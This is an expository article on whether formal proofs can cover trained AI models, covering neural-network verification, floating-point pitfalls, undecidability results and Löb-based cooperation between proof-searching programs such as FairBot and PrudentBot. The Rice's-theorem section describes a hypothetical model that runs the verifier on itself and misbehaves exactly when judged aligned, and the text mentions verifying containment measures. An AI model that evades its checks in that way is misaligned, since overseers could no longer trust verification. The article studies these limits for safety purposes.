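# Can formal proofs about AI systems' behaviour extend beyond their source code?

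## What a proof about a program says, and why trained models are harder

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program will behave. A proof covers every input in a stated set, not just the ones somebody tested. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes how engineers have long relied on such proofs for aircraft controllers, medical devices and some system software.

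People wrote those programs line by line. They write only a small part of today's AI systems, and a training procedure sets the rest, which is a huge collection of numbers. It is not obvious that proofs can cover behaviour that depends on those numbers. The question comes up in game theory, where logicians can use a result called Löb's theorem to prove that certain short programs will cooperate after reading each other's source code. Some people expect superintelligent systems to deal with each other in the same way. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Marcellino questioned this because the "source code" of such a system will probably be a neural network, and it is unclear that anyone could compute proofs about one. (A commenter guessed that later superintelligences may not be neural networks at all.) In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux,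 Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove outcomes for a small library of such programs, and they say the main work left is to bridge the gap between these toy programs and large neural networks.

### A proof that covers every input

Suppose a one-line program receives two numbers, x and y, and returns max(x − y, 0) + y, where max(a, 0) means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The claim is that the program returns the larger of the two for all numbers x and y.

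Testing can't establish this, because there are infinitely many pairs. A proof needs two cases. If x is at least y, then x − y is not negative, so the program returns (x − y) + y, which is x. If x is less than y, then x − y is negative, so the first term becomes 0 and the program returns y. Every pair falls under one of these cases, and in both the program returns the larger number.

The claim is a specification, which is a precise statement of the behaviour to be proved. The two-case argument is not yet a formal proof, though turning it into one is routine. A formal proof is a finite derivation in which every line is either a stated axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. This makes the argument longer and duller, but a simple program can check it without understanding it. A formal proof also has a definite length, which Duclaux and colleagues measure by counting symbols. They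 let language models write most of their proofs without trusting any of that work, because the checking core of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, accepts or rejects each proof regardless of its author.

Checking a proof shows only that it follows the rules of its proof system. The conclusion is guaranteed to be true only if that system is also sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Similarly, an automatic verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it reports every property that holds.

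Many results about neural networks come from a solver, a large program that searches for an input that breaks the specification and reports that none exists once it has covered all the possibilities. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system that contains a neural network, points out that most of these solvers have not been proved sound, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the result. If the solver also produces a certificate, a written-out proof that a separate and far smaller program can check, then one has to trust only the checker. The tool in that case study did not produce a complete certificate.

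### What training adds

The one-line program is also a neural network, and Bollig (2026) uses it as an example in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of numbers A, adds a list b and applies a simple function f, giving f(Ax + b). A common choice for f is the program's max(a, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The middle layer of Bollig's network has three units, which compute x − y, y and −y and apply f to each. The output adds the first two results and subtracts the third. Since f(y) − f(−y) = y whatever the sign of y, the network returns max(x − y, 0) + y.

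The numbers 1, −1 and 0 in its tables are the network's weights, and here somebody chose them for a reason. Bollig then keeps the structure but uses weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, which look much more like the product of training. He remarks that it is now "less clear" what the network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

That looks like a slightly inaccurate version of the same function. It doesn't meet the old specification, so a proof needs a new one, for instance that on inputs between 0 and 10 the output differs from the larger input by at most some amount e. Splitting into cases again gives e. Over that range the three units switch on and off in three combinations, and within each combination the network computes a linear formula. In two of them the error never exceeds 0.07. The third covers pairs in which the first number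 is more than 11.3 times the second. There the error gets much larger than the three sample values suggest, reaching 0.853 on the inputs 10 and 0, for which the network returns 10.853.

So it is possible to prove something about opaque weights, and the proof can reveal something that a few tests miss. But the weights contained no clue about what to prove, and finding the cases meant working through the switching pattern unit by unit. A network with n such units can have up to 2^n patterns.

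A large language model is the same kind of object, but vastly larger. People write the short inference code, which loads the weights and carries out the multiplications in order. There are billions of weights, and nobody has documented what any of them is for. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It produces one token at a time and adds each to the input for the next. Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes this as the text an AI emits "while reasoning to itself". The model generates the trace at run time, so it is in neither the code nor the weights. The trace differs from one question to the next, and the answer may depend on it.

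Somebody who read only the inference code would learn almost nothing about what the model does, since the same code with other weights is a different model. Still, as Bollig says, a network follows a precise sequence of instructions and is in principle open to formal verification. Weights and inference code together make up a finite program. (If the model picks its tokens partly at random, the random numbers count as one more input.)

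### What Rice's theorem forbids

People sometimes object that Rice's theorem of 1953 already rules such proofs out. The theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, sketch the proof in terms of AI. Suppose a verifier could correctly sort all models into aligned and misaligned. An adversary could then build a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code, misbehaves on some input if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if it is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong about this model either way, so no such verifier exists.

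Melo and colleagues stress that Rice's theorem concerns "arbitrary" programs. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but still allows proofs about a given program, such as the two-case proof above. Engineers can also choose to build only programs that come with proofs. Melo and colleagues show that a finite set of proved models and operations generates an infinite family of models with the same guarantee.

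Researchers disagree about how far the theorem reaches, even for arbitrary machines. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether one can decide that a machine is, say, contained or moral. At the other extreme, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI as safe infallibly, completely and tractably. Even this very strong claim allows the verification of one fixed system at one instant. But Gumbau Mezquita denies that any algorithm can tell in general whether the certificate will still hold after the system next changes itself. For ordinary trained models the practical consequence seems fairly mild: further training changes the weights, so the model needs a new proof.

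Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a more serious worry, because it applies to individual programs. If a consistent system of axioms includes ordinary arithmetic and a computer could list the axioms, some true statements cannot be proved from them. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in those axioms and stop only when it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but this cannot be proved from the axioms.

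This difficulty does not arise for a network that halts on every input and whose inputs have a bounded length. One can run it on each possible input and record every step. If the specification is true and a computer can check it on each run, the full record is a formal proof that the network meets the specification. Melo and colleagues note that inputs of L bits require 2^L runs.

### How long the proof would be

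There are too many possible prompts to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 9.5 × 10^93, prompts of exactly 20 tokens, which is roughly one sentence. A computer that ran the model a billion billion times per second would need about 3 × 10^68 years to test them all, and real prompts are often thousands of tokens long.

A usable proof must, like the two-case proof, cover enormous sets of inputs at once, for a reason that applies to all of them. Does such a reason always exist? Theorists have studied the worst case for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a network that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all, which is about the simplest question one could ask of it. For idealised transformers that take texts of any length and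 have no fixed limit on numerical precision, no algorithm can answer this in every case. An algorithm does exist if the length of the text is limited, or if every number is stored in a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. But it takes so much computation in the worst case that Sälzer and colleagues call fully automatic, sound and complete reasoning about fixed-width transformers practically intractable.

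*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) explains some of why proving things about transformers can take so much computation. A transformer whose size grows only moderately with a number N can count up to 2^(2^N), so the shortest text it accepts may be about that long. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm that decides whether such a transformer accepts anything needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

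Theorists designed these transformers to be hard. A trained model may be much more regular, and the results do not rule out a short proof about it. But they show that no general method will be efficient on every transformer, so a short proof about a particular model has to use something specific to that model.

### Four questions about any such proof

The claim that somebody has "verified" an AI system is vague by itself. Readers also need to know what object the proof is about, how long the proof is compared with checking every input, whether the proved statement settles the behaviour people care about, and whether the object analysed is the one that runs.

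A proof about an AI system might concern the inference code, the weights, some part of the network, a reasoning trace, a single answer, or the software around the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists AI-written code, scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks) and containment measures as candidates for formal verification. It also acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. These two positions are consistent, because a proof that a containment program blocks all network traffic can be valid without showing what the model inside will try to do.

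The natural baseline for a proof's length is exhaustive checking. A proof as long as the list of all runs is useful only for the smallest networks, and a much shorter proof must rely on some regularity in the network.

The hardest of the four questions is often whether the statement settles anything. Bollig asks when an image classifier for animals is correct. Presumably it is correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but proving that would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could write one would have little need for the network. Researchers therefore prove properties they can define, such as robustness, which means that small changes to a given image do not change its label. Robustness is useful, but a classifier that labels every picture a cat is also perfectly robust. Levine describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities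 that fails in a similar way, by giving a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A proof checker cannot catch this, because the proof has no error. *Towards Responsible AI* adds that when the specification also describes the world around the system, the guarantee is only as good as that description.

Even for the one-line program, the proof is correct but describes a slightly different program from the one that runs. The proof treats x and y as real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose x = 1 and y = −2^53 (about minus nine million billion) in the usual 64-bit format. The difference x − y is 2^53 + 1, which the format cannot hold, so it rounds to 2^53. Adding y then gives 0, although the larger input is 1.

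Networks perform many such operations, often with fewer digits. The default is 32 bits, and some specialised chips use 16 or even 8. The discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing tools produce, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which can come out as 0 when evaluated left to right and as 1 if the subtraction comes first. Parallel hardware may choose a different order on each run. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still fail to bound the outputs of the deployed one. A proof about the deployed network has to fix the number format and the order of every sum, or hold for all the orders the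 hardware might use.

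## Programs that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

Rounding and unexplained weights are not a problem for the programs that game theorists reason about. Each program is a few lines long, written entirely by people, and outputs one of two moves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proves how several such programs act towards each other, even though each one decides by searching for proofs about its opponent.

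### A Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each instead of 2. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

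Some theorists defend cooperation even here. Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, and Hofstadter later used "superrationality" for the idea that similar reasoners will reach the same answer. Barasz and colleagues regard this as very controversial. They make the more definite assumption that each player is a program and receives the other's source code before it moves.

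The people behind the programs now choose which programs to submit. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium (Tennenholtz, 2004) if neither person could gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are one example, but Howard and McAfee each found a better one in the 1980s. It uses a program now usually called CliqueBot, which compares the opponent's source code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. (A program can do this because it can contain instructions for reconstructing its own text, a technique called quining.) If both people submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one of them submits something else, CliqueBot defects and that person gets at most 1.

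CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, but it defects against nearly every other program. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, note that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so their programs would have defected against each other. A list of acceptable opponents would help a little, but programmers would then have to anticipate one another's programs. Simulating the opponent looks more promising, but when two programs that do this meet, each waits for the other to finish.

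### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs because one can encode programs and their computations as numbers.

This is an idealisation, because a program that searched through all proofs would never stop if no proof existed. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat FairBot as a formula of arithmetic that is true of an opponent exactly when the proof exists. LaVictoire and colleagues instead describe a program that can consult an oracle about what is provable. A real program would need a limit on its proof search, and Critch (2016) proved a version of the main result for such programs.

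Nobody can exploit FairBot if PA is sound, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and the opponent then really does. Consistency alone would not be enough. Suppose a FairBot searches instead for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This enlarged theory is consistent if PA is. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates if PA proves that 0 = 1, and defects otherwise. PA doesn't prove that 0 = 1, so the opponent defects. But the enlarged theory proves that the opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

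The outcome is much less obvious when two ordinary FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation is consistent with this rule, and mutual defection seems to be too. Löb's theorem of 1955 determines which one occurs.

Write □P for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "there is a PA proof of P". As Levine stresses, PA can use □P inside its own proofs, whereas "PA proves P" is a claim about PA from the outside. Löb's theorem concerns the sentence □P → P, which expresses "if P is provable, then P":

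**If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.**

Anyone who believes that PA is sound will accept □P → P for every P. Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove □P → P only when it also proves P. If P is a contradiction, written ⊥, the formula becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which means that PA proves no contradiction. PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

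The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability. If PA proves P, it also proves □P. PA proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q. And PA proves □P → □□P, so that whenever something is provable, it is provable that it is provable. The proof also needs a sentence S that refers to itself, which Gödel's methods supply. Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of the following:

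1. S ↔ (□S → P), because S was built to make this true.
2. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □S → □□S, by the third fact.
4. □S → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □S → P, from line 4 and the assumption □P → P.
6. S, from lines 1 and 5.
7. □S, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

Now take two FairBots, possibly with quite different code. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues argue as follows, with every line again a theorem of PA:

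1. □A → B and □B → A. This is what the two programs do: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other cooperates.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

So both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. Writing as Cousin it, he had worked out a closely related result in *AI cooperation in practice*, for two programs that search for a proof that they will both make the same move.

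The argument shows that both programs make whichever move requires a proof, even if that move is defection. For example, a program could cooperate by default and defect only if there is a proof that its opponent defects. The same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", prove that two of these programs defect against each other.

The FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in different theories. One could use PA plus "PA is consistent" and the other PA plus "PA is inconsistent". They still cooperate, because the five-line proof needs only PA, which both theories contain. A pair of ordinary FairBots is also a program equilibrium. Neither player can do better by switching programs, because getting 3 would require exploiting FairBot, which is impossible, and the next best payoff is the 2 they already get.

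### How to settle a contest without searching for proofs

FairBot belongs to a larger class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. More precisely, X is a modal agent if PA proves, for every opponent Z,

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ),

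where Y₁ to Yₙ are the simpler agents and φ is a formula in which every mention of an opponent's move stands inside a □. The program that always cooperates, CooperateBot, and the one that always defects, DefectBot, both qualify because their formulas mention no opponent at all. CliqueBot doesn't qualify, since it treats two opponents differently if they behave identically but have different texts.

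When two modal agents meet, each agent's formula refers to the other's move, which looks circular. An ordinary circular definition may have several solutions or none. If each player cooperates exactly when the other does, they can both cooperate or both defect. If the second player instead cooperates exactly when the first defects, no solution exists. Barasz and colleagues report that an earlier approach, which looked for strategies consistent with each other's outputs, ran into this problem.

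The □ removes it. The rules for □ make up Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL), which has a fixed-point theorem. If p occurs in φ(p) only inside a □, some formula that doesn't mention p solves p ↔ φ(p), and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, p ↔ □p makes p equivalent to the claim that p is provable. Its solution is "true", which is why FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Similarly, p ↔ ¬□p, where ¬ means "not", makes p equivalent to the claim that p is unprovable. Its solution is ¬□⊥, or "PA is consistent".

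One can compute the solution by evaluating the formulas on a chain of levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians call these levels possible worlds, but here they are only a device for calculation. A formula □P is true at a level exactly when P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every formula that starts with □ is true there, even □⊥. At level 1 and above, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0. Each agent's move at a level depends only on moves at lower levels, so the calculation is never circular.

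A statement □P can change from true to false going up the chain, but never back. The values at one level also determine the values at the next, so once two neighbouring levels agree, nothing changes again. A contest that involves k different □ statements must therefore settle after at most k changes, and its settled value is the agents' actual move. The level at which a result starts to hold determines how strong a theory is needed to prove it. PA proves a result that holds at every level. A result that holds only from level 1 upwards needs PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. A result that holds only from level 2 upwards needs PA+2, which also has the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

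Two FairBots cooperate at level 0, where every □ statement is true. They cooperate at level 1 because they did so at level 0, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. Against DefectBot, FairBot's condition is □⊥, because only an inconsistent PA could prove that DefectBot cooperates. So FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 onwards. FairBot's actual behaviour is therefore to defect, but proving this takes PA+1. PA isn't enough because it can't rule out its own inconsistency, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates.

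LaVictoire and colleagues mention a Haskell program that computes such outcomes efficiently, and for every pair of agents in their paper, some PA+n decides the outcome. This holds for modal agents but not for programs in general. Barasz and colleagues point out that it is easy to write a pair of agents whose contest no PA+n can decide.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although defecting would have given it 3. Barasz and colleagues see no reason to cooperate when the other side's behaviour doesn't depend on yours at all, though some people might consider it a virtue. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could be described as "cooperating" because it hasn't mutated into something worse, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

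They therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if the opponent passes two tests:

- **Reply test:** PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot test:** PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The reply test makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot and PA+1 doesn't prove falsehoods. FairBot passes, because PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. That leaves only the reply test, so PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate if there is a proof that the other does, and the five-line argument applies. PrudentBot also passes its own DefectBot test, so two PrudentBots cooperate too.

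The table gives the moves at each level, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The first letter is the first-named program's move. The last row is for a weaker PrudentBot that uses PA for both tests.

| Contest | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |
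| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot with PA only, and FairBot | C, C | D, C | D, D | D, D |

The weaker PrudentBot fails to cooperate with FairBot because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so the weaker PrudentBot defects against FairBot from level 1, and FairBot defects in return from level 2. The original PrudentBot avoids this because its DefectBot test adds the axiom that PA is consistent, which excludes level 0. The weaker version can't cooperate with a copy of itself either, for the same reason.

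Barasz and colleagues prove that no cleverer formula could do without DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent looks only at how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The agent's formula therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so the agent must cooperate with both. To tell them apart, it has to consider how they treat a third agent.

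Programs that one would expect to cooperate can still fail to do so because of the theories they use. A commenter on the post *Is there only one FairBot?* considers a FairBot that uses PA+1 instead of PA. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But it cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1, so only PA+2 can prove that it defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot therefore defects against it. Using a much stronger theory for PrudentBot's DefectBot test would, according to Barasz and colleagues, let it cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. But somebody could then write a FairBot that uses an even stronger theory. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post from 2025, counts this kind of sensitivity as a serious practical weakness, since a small difference between two theories that everyone considers sound shouldn't matter much.

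### No best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against the other programs in the table. Barasz and colleagues found it hard to define what it would mean for PrudentBot, or any other modal agent, to be the best.

The simplest definition of an optimal agent would require it to do at least as well as any other agent against every opponent. No agent can meet this definition, because for any agent X somebody could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Restricting the opponents to modal agents doesn't help much, because if two modal agents ever behave differently towards some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects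 against FairBot and PrudentBot.

An agent that no modal agent can exploit can still be exploited by other programs. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Against any given opponent, JustBot and FairBot make the same move. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they treat the two alike and none of them can exploit JustBot. But a program that reads its opponent's source code can cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which then gets 0.

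The last obstacle is that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with some programs that defect only at first. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define a program called WaitFairBot that defects at levels 0 to K whatever its opponent does. At each higher level, it cooperates if its opponent cooperated at every level from K to the one before, and otherwise defects. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot starts to do so at some level. If K is at least that large, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at level K, because WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot up to that level. WaitFairBot then never cooperates. An agent that starts defecting at a higher level would do better against this WaitFairBot, but would fail against one with a larger K.

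Barasz and colleagues leave open the possibility of a sensible definition of optimality. They suspect that PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents it is likely to meet, since programs like TrollBot seem unlikely to arise naturally. This guess about which opponents exist is plausible, but none of the theorems supports it.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem isn't the only way to prove cooperation. In 2023, Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* presented an alternative based on a lemma by James Payor:

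**If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.**

The assumption is more complicated than Löb's, but the proof is very short. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* sets it out like this:

1. x → (□x → x), by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

This proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence S, because x already has the structure that S supplied in Löb's proof. It also doesn't need the fact that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that the statement is provable.

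Let x be the claim that everyone in a group cooperates, and □x the claim that x can be proved. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) translates □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone does. Each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. It then follows from the lemma that everyone cooperates. The members can use different extensions of PA, in which case □x means that all of them can prove x. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof and about 18 for one that first derives Löb's theorem. The shorter proof is useful for groups, because in the direct approach each member reasons about the others' reasoning about everyone else.

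One commenter noticed that, strangely, this rule makes a member cooperate if it proves that no proof of group cooperation exists. "If P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, so the member would also have proved that the group was trustworthy. This can't happen if the theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that some sentence is unprovable would also prove the theory consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

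For two players, Payor's approach suggests a program that cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". In symbols, this is A ↔ □(□A → B), where A now stands for the program's cooperation and B for its opponent's. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, argues that this rule gives a more natural picture of cooperation than FairBot. The post checks cooperation by assuming that a program defects and looking for a contradiction among possible worlds. The contradiction appears two worlds deep with Payor's rule and four deep in the post's argument for FairBot.

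But this program is FairBot. If B is provable, then so is "if □A, then B", and the program cooperates. Conversely, suppose the program cooperates. Then there is a proof of "if □A, then B". The existence of that proof is itself provable, so A is provable, and so is □A. Combining the proof of □A with the proof of "if □A, then B" gives a proof of B. So A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, a July follow-up to the March post by the same author, reaches the same conclusion.

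So for two players, Payor's lemma changes the proof but not the behaviour. PA still cannot prove that the program defects against DefectBot without assuming that PA is consistent. In the comments on the March post, its author proposed a PrudentBot along Payor's lines, but then realised that it seemed to fail because of this gap.

Payor's lemma may matter more for reasoners that deal in probabilities. Löb's theorem makes "PA proves that its proofs of x are reliable" equivalent to "PA proves x". *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that nothing similar holds for probable beliefs, since someone can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate and still consider x very unlikely. Payor's lemma relies on fewer rules than Löb's theorem, and *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* reports a proposed proof of a probabilistic version. This is still well short of a probabilistic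 FairBot, because *Comparing Payor & Löb* leaves open how to turn the lemma into a decision procedure for uncertain reasoners.

### The line of code that makes the proofs work

All the proofs of mutual cooperation start from a fact like □A → B, meaning that if there is a proof that the first program cooperates, the second cooperates. For FairBot, this fact is a line of the program, so PA can verify it just by following the code. The rest of the argument uses only the rules for □, so it doesn't matter how fast the search procedure is or how messy the code is. Barasz and colleagues prove this in general by showing that the moves of two modal agents against each other depend only on their formulas.

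This explains how such short proofs can cover programs that search through infinitely many proofs. The specification is easy too, since "cooperate" is one of two possible outputs. The proofs assume that PA is sound, which few mathematicians doubt, and that each program has received the code its opponent actually runs, which is a much stronger assumption in practice. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial, and they warn that even versions with limited searches might need intractably long computations. They say explicitly that their theorems show this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

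A trained network has no line of code like FairBot's. Suppose a language model receives its opponent's code and must choose a move. Its inference code would be the same whether the model always cooperates after a valid proof, always ignores proofs, or changes its move depending on the formatting. The sentence □A → B would then be a claim about billions of weights and would have to be proved from them. Running both models would show their moves only after they had chosen, too late to inform either choice.

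People could instead write FairBot's rule into the software around the model. The model would search for a proof that the opponent cooperates, and the software would cooperate only if a small hand-written checker accepted the proof. If the theory was sound and the checker and surrounding software were correct, nobody could exploit this system, whatever the model's weights were. Mutual cooperation is harder to guarantee because the system must also cooperate whenever a proof exists, which depends on the model finding it. FairBot guarantees this by searching exhaustively.

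## The same proofs with limited time and memory

A real program must eventually stop searching for a proof and make a move. DupocBot(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is a version of FairBot that checks only the proofs of at most k symbols. It cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. CupodBot(k) instead cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it.

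The size of the budget matters even against the simplest opponents. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects. If the proof system is sound, then at any budget no opponent can exploit DupocBot, and CupodBot never exploits an opponent.

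### Löb's theorem with a budget

Two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome, and about 95% predicted defection. Defection seems inevitable because each copy needs a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the other finds such a proof, and so on, and an endless chain of proofs can't fit into k symbols.

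The reason is a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved for this purpose. (The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version in 2019.) Let S be the programs' proof system, and write □ₖP for "S has a proof of P with at most k symbols". If P(k) is a statement that mentions k, the theorem for a budget of k symbols is:

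**If S proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all large k, then for all large enough k, S has a proof of P(k) with at most k symbols.**

For two DupocBots, P(k) is the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. DupocBot's code makes □ₖP(k) → P(k) true, and S can verify this by following the code. So the proof each copy needs fits within its budget.

The theorem relies on two assumptions about efficiency. S must be able to write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. And if a statement has a proof of n symbols, S must be able to prove that such a proof exists without using too many more symbols. Critch calls the limit on this cost the proof expansion function. He expects it to be roughly proportional to n for practical theorem provers, because a program can check a proof in time proportional to its length. Suppose the limit is cn for some constant c. The argument then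 goes like this:

1. Build a sentence Q(k) that is equivalent to "if Q(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then P(k)".
2. Suppose Q(k) has such a proof. Then S can prove that it does, in at most c√k symbols.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of P(k). It takes about (1 + c)√k symbols plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k if k is large.
4. So □ₖP(k) is true, and P(k) follows by the theorem's assumption. This shows that Q(k) is true for all large k.
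5. Steps 1 to 4 make up a single proof that covers all large k at once. To get a proof of Q(k) for a particular k, one only has to write k into it, which adds about log k symbols. For large k, the result is shorter than √k symbols.
6. The supposition in step 2 is therefore true, and P(k) follows.

The general proof has a fixed length, and only the digits of k get longer as the budget grows. Step 5 would fail in the textbook notation for PA, which writes 5 as SSSSS0, because writing k would then take more than k symbols.

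Critch proves mutual cooperation between any two programs, identical or not, that each cooperate whenever a short enough proof of the other's cooperation exists. Their limits on proof length can differ, but both must be large, and each must increase with the length of the opponent's code.

### Two weak points in the 2016 argument

Levine asks mathematicians to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, and then to use a "repaired" version of the cooperation argument. Levine doesn't explain either phrase in the problem statement, but they may refer to two weak points in the 2016 preprint.

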